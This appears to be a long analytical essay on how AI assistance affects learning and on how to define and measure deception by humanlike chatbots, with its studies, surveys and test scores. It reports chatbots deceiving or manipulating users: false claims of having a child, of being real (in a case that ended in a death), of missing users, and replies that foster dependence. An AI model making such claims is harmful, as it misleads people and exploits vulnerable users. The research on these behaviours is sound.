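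In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how practising with AI affected nearly 1,000 school students' grades once it was taken away. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment ran at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions. Some students practised with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, whose instructions included safeguards for learning. Both ran on GPT-4. Compared with students who had no AI, grades during practice were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. Without the AI, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than those who had never had it, a relative difference equivalent to averaging about 50 marks instead of 60. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided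 this loss.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. In their first experiment, participants solved 12 fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then three more without it. Those who had used GPT-5 skipped more of the last three problems and solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for the others.

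That gap was probably too large, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed many weak participants from the group without AI, while those with AI could pass by copying. In a second experiment, the researchers instead excluded people based on a test taken before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71% and 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76% and 89%).

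In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Differences in motivation may explain part of this gap. People who had access to the AI but said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access, presumably because those who ignored it were more motivated.

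Participants who used AI are also unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in fifteen minutes. They had less practice, and they lost access to the AI without warning in a task that paid nothing extra for right answers. Some may have stopped trying. That still matters if it becomes a habit, but Grace Liu and her colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and don't know whether the effect lasts.

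Other evidence contradicts the claim that using AI generally makes people learn less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later their lead was 3.9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests.

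How people use AI probably explains some of the disagreement. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9%, or roughly six students, had it do the work for them. Their essays were much better than those of students without AI in the first session but no better a week later. With so few students, this comparison is weak by itself. But Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly chose which learners to steer towards more active ways of using the same AI, and the steering raised later test scores in four of them.

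Study time also matters. The undergraduates had little else to do in the laboratory, and both groups studied for about the same length of time. At home, many students would use AI to finish sooner. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of activity logs from the maths platform ALEKS, links generative AI to students spending less time on problems and learning less from them. Four of its authors work for the company that owns ALEKS.

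Most of this research measures what people fail to learn, rather than whether they lose skills they already have. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not of junior ones. To find out whether Helen is losing her skills, researchers would have to test her without AI now and again in a year, and compare her with accountants who kept working without it.

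### When is a lost skill a harm?

People have always given up skills they no longer needed. Few drivers can repair an engine, and most would rather pay a mechanic than learn. If Helen forgets how to do long division, she loses very little, because calculators are cheap and almost never wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues accept this argument for narrow skills but not for the broad ones that people hand over to language models, such as writing, judgement and critical reasoning. They argue that models are not yet reliable enough across all these areas, and that losing these skills would affect much more than the tasks people delegate. The first objection weakens as models improve, but the second applies even if models are reliable, because someone who can't reason well may also be unable to decide what to ask for or whether the answer suits them.

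It also matters whether the person was supposed to be learning. An experienced lawyer who lets AI format her references has specialised, but a student who lets it do his fractions may be unable to follow algebra next year, even if he never needs to add fractions by hand as an adult.

Losing a skill is especially harmful if people need it to check the AI. Suppose Helen gets out of practice, and the average time she needs to find an error doubles from 5 minutes to 10. In Lijo's model, the error rate below which she should stop checking also doubles, from 0.85% to about 1.7%. If the AI is wrong more often than that, twice as many errors will remain in her finished work, even though she still does the right amount of checking for someone with her skills.

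## When does a humanlike chatbot deceive its users?

Unlike the accuracy of a tax answer, deception depends partly on what the user comes to believe and, on some definitions, on what the deceiver intended. Suppose the app that Dennis talks to every evening greets him with "I missed you today", and he comes to believe that it did. Researchers who define deception differently will disagree about whether the app deceived him, and they will look for different evidence.

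### Does deception need an intention?

Traditionally, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) starts from this definition. By this definition, Dennis's false belief isn't enough to show that he was deceived. Someone must also have intended him to have it while knowing or believing that it was false. That could be the company, and the best evidence would be something like an internal email proposing that the app claim to miss people so that they come back. It could also be the chatbot itself, but philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions.

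Berger tries to avoid this dispute by replacing beliefs and desires with any internal states that guide behaviour in the same way, which even a thermostat has in a very simple form. On this account, a chatbot strategically deceives Dennis if it represents the claim as false, is disposed to make him accept it, and produces the greeting for that reason. A fixed greeting written by the company wouldn't count as strategic deception by the chatbot. Evidence of such deception would have to come partly from the model's inner workings.

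Many critics of humanlike design think a chatbot can deceive users without anyone intending it to. In *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020), Amanda and Noel Sharkey argue that robots can create false beliefs whether or not anyone means them to, and that we should focus on the deceived rather than the deceiver. They think such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. *Chatbots Are Not People* (2023), a report by the campaign group Public Citizen, also says that a system needs only to be capable of systematically inducing false beliefs to count as deceptive. Evidence of deception would then need to show that users hold a false belief and that it is linked to the design. For example, a trial might show that users who see "I missed you today" are more likely to think the app missed them than users who see "Good evening".

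In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Judith Simon gives practical reasons for this view. Intentions are hard to prove, and unintended deception can do the same harm. Simon compares this with discrimination law, where it is much harder to prove that an employer meant to discriminate than to show that a practice affects groups differently.

But Simon concedes that dropping intention blurs the difference between being deceived and making a mistake. If a man decides that his satnav is cross with him, it seems unfair to accuse the manufacturer of deceiving him. A definition by Dung, which Berger discusses, helps separate the two by requiring the deceptive behaviour to occur *because* the false belief serves the deceiver's goals. We could apply this to companies. The satnav wouldn't count as deception. But an app's makers might test ten greetings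 and keep "I missed you today" because users who believed it paid for longer. That would count as deception even if nobody at the company had thought about whether the greeting was true.

### What would users believe on reflection?

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also doesn't require intent for deception, but doesn't want researchers or companies to decide which beliefs are correct. Tarsney defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think about it. These conditions don't require people to reason well.

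For a yes/no question, let p be the probability someone gives to "yes" before the statement, p′ the probability afterwards, and q the probability she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. The statement misleads her if:

|p′ − q| > |p − q|

Suppose Dennis first thinks there is a 10% chance that the app notices his absence, and a month of greetings raises his estimate to 60%. If he would put the chance at 1% after reading about how the app works, the greetings have moved him from 9 percentage points above that informed estimate to 59 above it.

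This definition covers true statements that mislead, such as a list of only the favourable facts. It also covers some well-meant concealment. For example, a chatbot could be deceptive if it hid evidence about a vaccine's side effects to persuade people that vaccines are generally safe, even though that belief is justified.

To apply the definition, researchers would measure people's beliefs before and after they used a chatbot, and again under conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours for a single model, so he suggests using other AI systems to do part of the work.

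The definition works less well for questions on which informed people disagree. Suppose two users each think there is a 5% chance that the app has feelings, and a greeting raises both estimates to 20%. After reading everything available, the first would settle on 2% and the second on 25%. The greeting has misled the first user and brought the second closer to her considered view. Whether it is deceptive overall may then depend on which kind of user is more common.

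### When users play along

The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term *banal deception* for everyday illusions that are part of how a technology works. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. In Natale's words, users "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception". For example, a user might know that the app sends everyone the same greeting and let themselves enjoy it anyway.

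A single false statement wouldn't be good evidence of banal deception, because the deception's effects build up through routine use. Narwane and colleagues therefore want audits that follow interactions over time instead of examining screenshots. They also recognise that the friendly cues that mislead users also help them. They ask when assistance becomes deception but don't offer a test, so researchers would have to add one before using the concept to count deceived users.

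The definitions give different verdicts on similar cases:

| Case | Intention required | False belief produced by design | Tarsney | Banal deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company wants users to think the app missed them, and they do | Yes, if the company thinks it untrue | Yes, if it is untrue | Yes, if they would reject the idea on reflection | Yes |
| Designers only wanted a friendly tone, but users think the app missed them | No | Yes, if it is untrue | Yes, if they would reject the idea on reflection | Yes |
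| Users think the app has feelings, and still would after studying the evidence | Only if someone meant to mislead them | Yes, if they are wrong | No | Possibly |
| Users enjoy the greeting without believing it | No | No | No | Yes |

### Four levels of humanlike claims

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, classify systems by what they claim about themselves. A system can claim *humanlikeness* by looking or talking like a person, *agency* by presenting itself as acting on its own goals, and *selfhood* by claiming a lasting identity with feelings or other deep mental states. Each claim builds on the one before:

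| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nothing humanlike | "Battery: 20%" | Cleaning robots, drones |
| 1: transparent | Humanlikeness, while being open about being a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most uses |
| 2: implicit | Humanlikeness and agency | "I believe in you! Keep going!" | With a strong reason, such as encouraging exercise |
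| 3: explicit | Humanlikeness, agency and selfhood | "I'll be very upset if you don't" (take your medication) | Rarely, as when a life is at risk |

The examples for Levels 1 to 3 come from the paper. It gives no example sentence for Level 0 because it treats the use of human speech as a claim to humanlikeness. A bare status message is probably the closest that words can get to that level. An ordinary chatbot is therefore at Level 1 or above. Replika, which tells users that it loves and misses them, is at Level 3, and so is Dennis's app. Babel and colleagues want users to give informed consent at every level, through a proper discussion rather than a clause in the terms of service.

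The levels are useful for describing products, but they would be hard to use as a measurement. A robot vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" is at Level 3, but Babel and colleagues say it could return to Level 1 by adding that it is a robot and can't really love things. Anyone coding conversations would need to know how long such a correction lasts. If an app tells Dennis every night that it loves him and reminds him once a month that it is a machine, it could be at either level.

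A higher-level claim can also be less clearly false. One Level 2 example is an educational toy that tells a child "I learn so much when you read to me!" Engineers could easily check whether the toy learns anything from being read to, but they would find it much harder to check a Level 3 claim to be upset. The paper is also inconsistent about intention, because it defines deception as deliberate but counts unintentional humanlike design as deceptive.

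### From a claim to a deceived user

A product's level can't show that anyone believed its claims. Babel and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on artificial companions by G. Y. Y. Wu, which attributes deception to three factors: the user is exposed to deceptive design features, internalises the false picture those features present, and is vulnerable.

Exposure, belief and vulnerability require different evidence. Suppose 1,000 people use an app that claims to miss them. The app's messages are enough to show that all 1,000 were exposed to the claim. Researchers would have to study the users' beliefs to find that 200 of them accept it, and their circumstances to find that 50 of those 200 are vulnerable, perhaps because they have nobody else to talk to. If deception requires all three conditions, the app has deceived 50 people, although a researcher who audited only its messages might count 1,000.

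The third condition, vulnerability, is questionable as part of a definition. A happy user with plenty of friends can also come to believe that an app misses her, and it seems odd to say the app hasn't deceived her just because she won't be harmed. Vulnerability is more useful for predicting which deceived users will suffer.

### Don't users know that it is a machine?

One objection is that nobody is deceived, because users know they are talking to a machine. Replika's maker, for example, openly calls it an "AI friend". People also attribute feelings to things without believing the things have them. The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers say the shapes are fighting, chasing and wanting to escape, but presumably few believe that the shapes want anything.

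Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that conversations with chatbots should be understood as make-believe, and that a chatbot's literally meaningless outputs have meaning within the fiction. If so, when Dennis tells his sister that the app "cares" about him, he may be no more deceived than someone who calls Iago wicked. Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, also argues that a robot's signals of inner states it lacks are not best thought of as deception. He most strongly criticizes robots that hide capacities they do have, such as one that looks away while its cameras keep recording.

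The objection is a good reason not to count affectionate language as evidence of deception. But users can know that a chatbot is a machine and still be wrong about it in other ways. Simon distinguishes deception about whether a user is talking to a human from deception about what an AI can do. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot, attributed empathy to it even when they knew it was a program. Dennis may know that his app is software and still believe it will keep his secrets or put his interests ahead of the company's.

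In a 2024 essay, the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that mistaking a chatbot for a person undermines users' autonomy, because it disconnects what they do from what they are trying to do. She compares these users to victims of the "hi mum" scam, in which a stranger poses as someone's child and asks for money. The victim wants to help her child, but sending the money doesn't do that. Similarly, a customer might be patient with a help-desk chatbot because she imagines a person is typing and wants to spare their feelings, when there are no feelings to spare. These false beliefs also concern something that a reasonable person would want to know before deciding how to act.

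According to Babel and colleagues, Marchegiani argues in a 2025 article that this problem can persist when users know they are talking to a chatbot, because they may still apply social norms that don't fit. Some companion users do seem to feel social obligations to their chatbots. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes research in which people felt that Replika had needs and emotions they must attend to. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found users who felt obliged to protect their companion's "memories", although they did not fully recognise it as conscious.

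Suppose Dennis turns down dinner with his son because he has promised the app he will be back by ten and doesn't want to let it down. If the app can't be let down, he has given up the dinner because of a false belief, even though he could have said it was a machine if asked. But if he went home because he enjoys his routine, his choice didn't depend on a false belief. Researchers have to ask for his reasons to tell these cases apart. Politeness alone is weak evidence of a false belief, since people can thank a machine out of habit.

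People also may not usually keep applying social norms once they know they are talking to a machine. Marchegiani cites a study in which a chatbot sold as much as experienced human workers when customers didn't know what it was, but sales fell by 80% when they did. This supports her concern about undisclosed chatbots. It also suggests that many people stop treating a chatbot like a person once they know what it is, at least when it is trying to sell them something. Experiments on humanlike cues can help show when this happens.

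### Is "I feel sad for you" false?

Much of this debate assumes that chatbots have no feelings. If a chatbot says "I feel sad for you" and does feel sad, it is telling the truth. Simon considers it obvious that current systems have neither consciousness nor empathy. But *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) treats it as an open question whether attributing a mind to a language model could be reasonable.

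Babel and colleagues say in a footnote that they "intentionally remain agnostic about AI sentience", but they also call artificial selfhood "an explicit lie" at present and say that a machine cannot have emotions or intentions. They could argue, without taking a position on sentience, that some chatbots lack a lasting identity because they keep no memories between conversations. But they can't consistently be agnostic about sentience and certain that machines have no emotions, unless they mean emotions that needn't involve feeling anything.

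AI companies disagree about this too. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. Oddly, under the traditional definition of deception, the same chatbot message can be deceptive or not depending on what the company's leaders believe. If they are sure that AI feels nothing and have their chatbot say "I feel sad for you", they are spreading a claim they believe to be false. Leaders who are unsure would not be doing that, although they would be conveying more confidence than they have.

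A better complaint about "I feel sad for you" is that the chatbot has no adequate basis for saying it. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing AI systems, treats a statement as unreliable if it conflicts with the evidence or claims more than the evidence supports. It counts an unreliable statement as deceptive only if correcting it could materially change what the user understands, relies on or decides. An auditor could therefore object to "I feel sad for you" without proving that the chatbot feels nothing. A model that has learned to produce fitting replies might write those words whether or not it felt anything, so the words are poor evidence of feeling.

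Level 1 reminders often tell users that the system is "just" a robot and can't really love anything. If nobody knows whether that is true, the denial goes beyond the evidence too. A more careful chatbot could tell Dennis that it is an AI, that experts disagree about whether such systems can feel anything, and that he shouldn't treat its expressions of sadness as evidence that it has feelings.

### Claims that are false on any view

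Fortunately, researchers can check many humanlike claims without settling whether machines can be conscious:

| Claim | How to check it | Does the answer depend on machine consciousness? |
|---|---|---|
| "I had a lonely childhood" | The system never was a child | No |
| "I'm a licensed therapist" | Look for the licence | No |
| "I thought about you all afternoon" | See whether the system did any processing about the user between conversations | No, if it did none |
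| "I'll remember this next week" | See whether the app stores it | No |
| "I care about you" | Decide whether "care" means a feeling or a tendency to help | Only if it means a feeling |
| "I feel sad for you" | No agreed test | Yes |

Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* reports that a Meta AI chatbot told a Facebook group that it had a gifted and disabled child, which is false under any theory of consciousness. CDT (2026), a digital rights organisation, puts chatbots that claim to be therapists in the same category as chatbots that falsely imply they experience conversations in a meaningful way. Anyone counting misleading statements should record the two kinds of claim separately, because people who disagree about whether machines have minds can still agree that a chatbot is not a licensed therapist.

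Even a certainly false claim does not necessarily deceive anyone. If a user asks a chatbot to play a sailor from Lisbon, its stories about a Lisbon childhood are part of a game he chose. They become deceptive if he later asks seriously whether any of it happened and the chatbot convinces him that it did.

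## How can researchers tell whether users have been misled?

A chat log can prove that an app typed "I missed you today", but not that Dennis believed it. To find out whether the greeting misled him, researchers need evidence about Dennis himself. Studies in this area use four kinds of indicator:

| Indicator | Example | Could it appear without a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike cues in the output | The app types "I missed you today" | Easily: Dennis may take it as a pleasantry |
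| Ratings of humanlikeness | Dennis gives the app 4 out of 5 for "humanlike" | Easily: it does write like a person |
| Stated beliefs about the system | Dennis says the app noticed he was away | Sometimes: he may be joking |
| Behaviour that makes sense only if someone holds a false belief | Dennis pays to let the app know he'll be late | Rarely |

Most definitions of deception require a false belief, so only Dennis's stated beliefs and this sort of behaviour bear directly on it. People can rate a chatbot as humanlike without being mistaken about anything. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people what had made a chatbot seem human or not, respondents mostly mentioned things they could observe, such as the flow of the conversation (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it replied (22.5%).

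Cues are an even less direct sign, because people react to them differently. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression made chatbots seem more conscious overall, but the same cue had opposite effects on different people. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, a phrase like "I might be wrong" also makes a chatbot seem more conscious. A company might add that phrase to make users check the answers, so it would be odd to count it as evidence of deception.

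### Experiments on humanlike cues

Most experiments on humanlike design measure ratings. The six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also tested the humanlike features separately. A human name, an informal style and uneven response times raised the chatbot's humanlikeness rating by 0.204 points, and a warm, inquisitive manner raised it by 0.181. The most humanlike chatbot was rated 0.386 points higher than the plainest one, roughly the sum of the two effects.

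Overall, people wrote more to the humanlike version but trusted it no more. In Brazil, humanlike design increased self-reported trust and made people more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human name and style but no added warmth reduced self-reported trust and made people less inclined to see it as a friend. These national differences are uncertain because the researchers made 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries. About five would be statistically significant by chance even if the design had no effect.

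The experiment did not measure any belief that could be shown to be false. The researchers told participants they were talking to an AI, and nobody can mark a rating of its consciousness right or wrong. In the trust game, participants could send some of their 100 points to the AI, which received triple the amount and decided how much to return. Because the AI really could return points, sending them was a gamble and didn't show that participants were confused.

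The researchers also instructed the chatbot not to claim to be human or to have emotions. This was a reasonable ethical precaution, but it removed the claims that worry critics most. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an app that tells people it missed them.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a simulated AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser had eight versions, each combining a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a bot code, and a friendly or machine-like writing style. On a seven-point scale, friendly writing raised humanlikeness ratings by 0.29 points and the human photo by 0.20, while the name made almost no difference. None of these cues had a significant direct effect on trust.

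Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that anthropomorphism makes advice seem less risky by increasing trust. They base this on the finding that people who rated the adviser as more humanlike also trusted it more. But they randomised the cues, not the ratings, and someone who simply liked the adviser might have given it high marks for everything. Even if the link is causal, it is very weak. The most humanlike version scored 0.572 points higher for humanlikeness than the most machine-like one. In the study's estimates, each point of humanlikeness goes with 0.218 points more trust in the adviser's competence, and each point of that trust with 0.320 points less perceived risk:

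0.572 × 0.218 × 0.320 ≈ 0.04

That is a reduction of 0.04 points on a seven-point scale. Overall, though, people who found the adviser more humanlike thought the investment was slightly riskier (a correlation of 0.10).

This study didn't measure a false belief either. It covered humanlikeness, trust, financial knowledge and perceived risk, but didn't ask whether participants thought David was a real person. Researchers could have asked that in a few seconds and marked each answer right or wrong.

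Feeling close to an AI is also not enough to show that a user has been misled. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that warmer and more competent replies made people feel closer to an AI, but readers feel close to characters in novels without being deceived.

### How many people think chatbots are conscious?

Researchers can use surveys to ask users about their beliefs directly, but the results depend heavily on the wording. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports that two-thirds of respondents to a survey by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. The researchers' own summary of the study, which covered 300 US residents, is more cautious and says most participants were willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to language models. Yet in another notice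 from the university, *Is AI Conscious?*, Colombatto described AI consciousness as "already a reality" for most of the public. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* went further, reporting that most people believe these models have conscious experiences "just like humans".

A survey that asked for probabilities gives a very different impression. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, which the survey defined for them. The median answer was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. The averages were higher, about 16% and 12%, because a minority gave high probabilities.

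The two surveys may not disagree at all. Suppose 100 people hold these views:

| Chance that AI is conscious now | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0% | 33 |
| 5% | 37 |
| 30% | 20 |
| 80% | 10 |

Two-thirds of these invented people see some possibility that AI is conscious, but only 10% think it more likely than not. Their median probability is 5% and their average is about 16%. They would therefore fit both surveys, and a newspaper could report that either 67% or 10% of them believe in conscious AI.

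A question can also rule out some answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked some participants to name the year by which conscious AI would be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, without letting them answer "never". But when asked about that possibility separately, the public gave a median 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience.

Because "conscious" was left undefined, some of the 75% who rated the chatbot as conscious in the ten-country survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues may only have meant that it was alert and responded sensibly. These surveys date from 2024 or earlier, and today's chatbots are much more capable, so people may think differently about them now.

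### What people may mean by "it's conscious"

Even a clear yes doesn't necessarily express a belief. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, distinguishes ten attitudes that might lead someone to call a chatbot conscious. Here is how seven of them might look in Dennis's case, with some possible ways to tell them apart:

| Attitude | Why Dennis says it | A possible sign |
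|---|---|---|
| Conformity | It seems to be the expected answer | He answers differently when the question is more neutral |
| Allegiance | He wants to support other users on a fan forum | He says it there but never acts on it |
| Imagination | It makes the conversations more enjoyable | He drops it when someone asks him seriously |
| Acceptance | He wants to be on the safe side in case the app can suffer | He treats it kindly but won't say that it is conscious |
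| Unbiased belief | It seems conscious to him | He reconsiders when he sees good evidence against it |
| Biased belief | He wants it to be true | He explains the evidence away |
| Delusion | He is completely convinced | No evidence moves him, and the conviction damages his life |

Only the last three are full beliefs, but a survey might record the same answer for all seven. To help tell them apart, researchers could ask Dennis how sure he is, what would change his mind, and whether he has ever done anything differently because of the belief.

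Peters also points out that people can hold attitudes they don't report. A woman might deny that her chatbot is conscious but feel guilty after insulting it. Surveys about AI consciousness have relied on self-reports, so they would miss such attitudes. However, guilt is weak evidence of a hidden belief, since people also cry at films without thinking that anyone has died.

### Behaviour that depends on a false belief

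Tech Policy Press mentions a case, first reported by Reuters, in which a chatbot told a cognitively impaired man that it was real and invited him to meet it at a New York City apartment. He fell on his way there and died. His journey is strong evidence that he believed the chatbot was real, since he would have had no reason to travel to meet someone he knew didn't exist.

Most behaviour is harder to interpret. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small study in which people confided more in a chatbot when researchers presented it as human, even though the participants knew it wasn't. A researcher who treated confiding as a sign of deception would have wrongly counted these people as deceived.

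Researchers can also study false beliefs by creating them in experiments. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 492 people held online conversations with partners whose replies either humans or a language model had written beforehand. In deep conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human. PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* reports that people who thought their partner was an AI felt less close and wrote shorter replies, whether or not they were right.

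This is good evidence that people behave differently when they believe their partner is human. It can't show how often ordinary chatbot users mistakenly believe this, because the researchers induced the belief.

### What do reminders test?

If a false belief causes someone's behaviour, correcting the belief should change the behaviour. Researchers could therefore test for deception by reminding users that a chatbot isn't human, and some governments already require such reminders. Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, describes a New York law that requires a companion app to tell its users at least once every three hours that it isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion". California has passed a similar law that focuses more narrowly on minors.

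Research on disclosure has had mixed results. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites studies in which disclaimers made users more cautious, but also customer-service research in which revealing that a chatbot was artificial didn't necessarily make it seem less sociable or helpful. *The Embodied Hijack* cites evidence that people still perceive a mind in a system after researchers tell them it is artificial.

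When a reminder changes nothing, one might conclude that nobody held a false belief. But people may also have missed or disbelieved the reminder, or the false belief may not have affected what they did. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure beliefs as well as behaviour, both before and after the reminder:

| Belief before | Belief after | Behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
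| Correct | Correct | Unchanged | There was no false belief to correct |
| False | False | Unchanged | The reminder failed |
| False | Correct | Unchanged | The belief wasn't driving the behaviour |
| False | Correct | Changed | The belief probably mattered |
| Correct | Correct | Changed | The reminder worked in some other way, such as by making the person sad |

The reminder also has to address what the user is mistaken about. Dennis knows that his app is software, so he learns nothing new from "I am not a human." He might still think it waits for him at ten o'clock, and he could go on thinking so after many such reminders.

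The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleague Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that requiring reminders that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises their case. People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions aren't human, and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder could make them more attached. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone, and they fear that in the most extreme cases it could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

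They make a good case against assuming that reminders are harmless. But their argument combines findings about attachment, confiding and sadness, which don't establish what happens when an app sends reminders every three hours. So neither the harm nor the benefit has been proven. They don't oppose all reminders, and think reminders may be less risky in less emotional conversations.

If most users already know they are talking to a chatbot, this kind of reminder is a poor test for deception because it corrects a mistake few of them make.

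### A study that could show deception

The closest existing study tested messages about chatbots rather than cues from a chatbot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults to watch either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups.

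A second experiment, with 604 people, found the same result and also tested whether participants relied on a model's answers to factual questions. The machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers, but the companion video was the one that had changed beliefs about the models' minds, so the study doesn't show that believing in a chatbot's mind leads people to accept bad answers. For many of the 40 capacities, there is also no agreed answer about whether models have them, and some participants may have repeated what the video had just told them.

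A better test of Dennis's greeting would need a control group, a belief question with a right answer and a decision that requires users to give something up. Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people to use a companion app every evening for a month. The app greets half of them with "I missed you today" and the rest with "Good evening! How was your day?", which is about as friendly but makes no claim about the app. If the control greeting were cold, the researchers couldn't tell whether the claim or the warmth had caused any difference between the groups.

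After two weeks, the researchers ask everyone whether the app does anything related to them between conversations. The engineers can confirm that it doesn't. The researchers then announce that the app will be closed the following evening. Participants can give up £1 of their payment to have a message sent telling the app that they won't be coming. The researchers explain that the message won't affect any later conversation. Someone who understands that the app isn't waiting has little reason to pay. A few people might do it for fun, and the control group would show roughly how many.

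The results might look like this:

| | "I missed you today" | "Good evening!" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly think the app does something between conversations | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Pay £1 for the message | 9% | 4% | 5 points |

The greeting would then have misled about 12 people in 100 and led about five in 100 to spend money for no good reason. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in payments would run from about 3 to 7 points. With 100 in each group, it would run from about −2 to 12, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the greeting had no effect on payments. To call this deception in the traditional sense, they would also need evidence of what the company intended.

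Finally, the researchers could explain to half of each group that the app does nothing between conversations, then offer everyone the same choice a week later. If the share of the "I missed you" group who paid fell to 4% among those who had read the explanation but stayed at 9% among the others, the false belief was probably responsible. If those who had read it answered the belief question correctly but kept paying, affection or politeness would be a better explanation.

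## What do tests of the chatbot alone show about its users?

The trial of "I missed you today" would need 2,000 people and last a month, and the company might change the chatbot before it ended. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists May and June updates to ChatGPT's default model, and announces its replacement in August. Companies and researchers therefore often test a chatbot without users.

In these tests, the chatbot replies to a message from a fixed list or from another language model playing a user. A separate model, the grader, then compares the reply with a written policy. If the message is "You're the only one who gets me, so I've stopped seeing my friends," the grader would probably pass a sympathetic reply that asked about the friends and fail one that read "You don't need them. You have me." The score is usually the share of replies that pass.

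### OpenAI's emotional reliance score

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for emotional reliance, built from more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The chatbot writes a reply, and a grader checks it for anything that OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence disallows. The score, called *not_unsafe*, is the share of replies with no such content. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507, and the October version scored 0.976.

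A reply can pass this test without helping the user. For example, a chatbot that answered every mention of loneliness with a helpline number might get a perfect score.

OpenAI deliberately chose test cases that its existing models handled badly, because a test that every model passes can't show which is better. The August score therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled half of all emotional conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the test conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from past models, so the chatbot has to break from the pattern of those replies.

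Choosing cases this way can exaggerate progress. Suppose two models are equally good, but each mishandles a different 1% of conversations. If a company builds its test from the old model's failures, the old model will score 0 and the new one will score 1.

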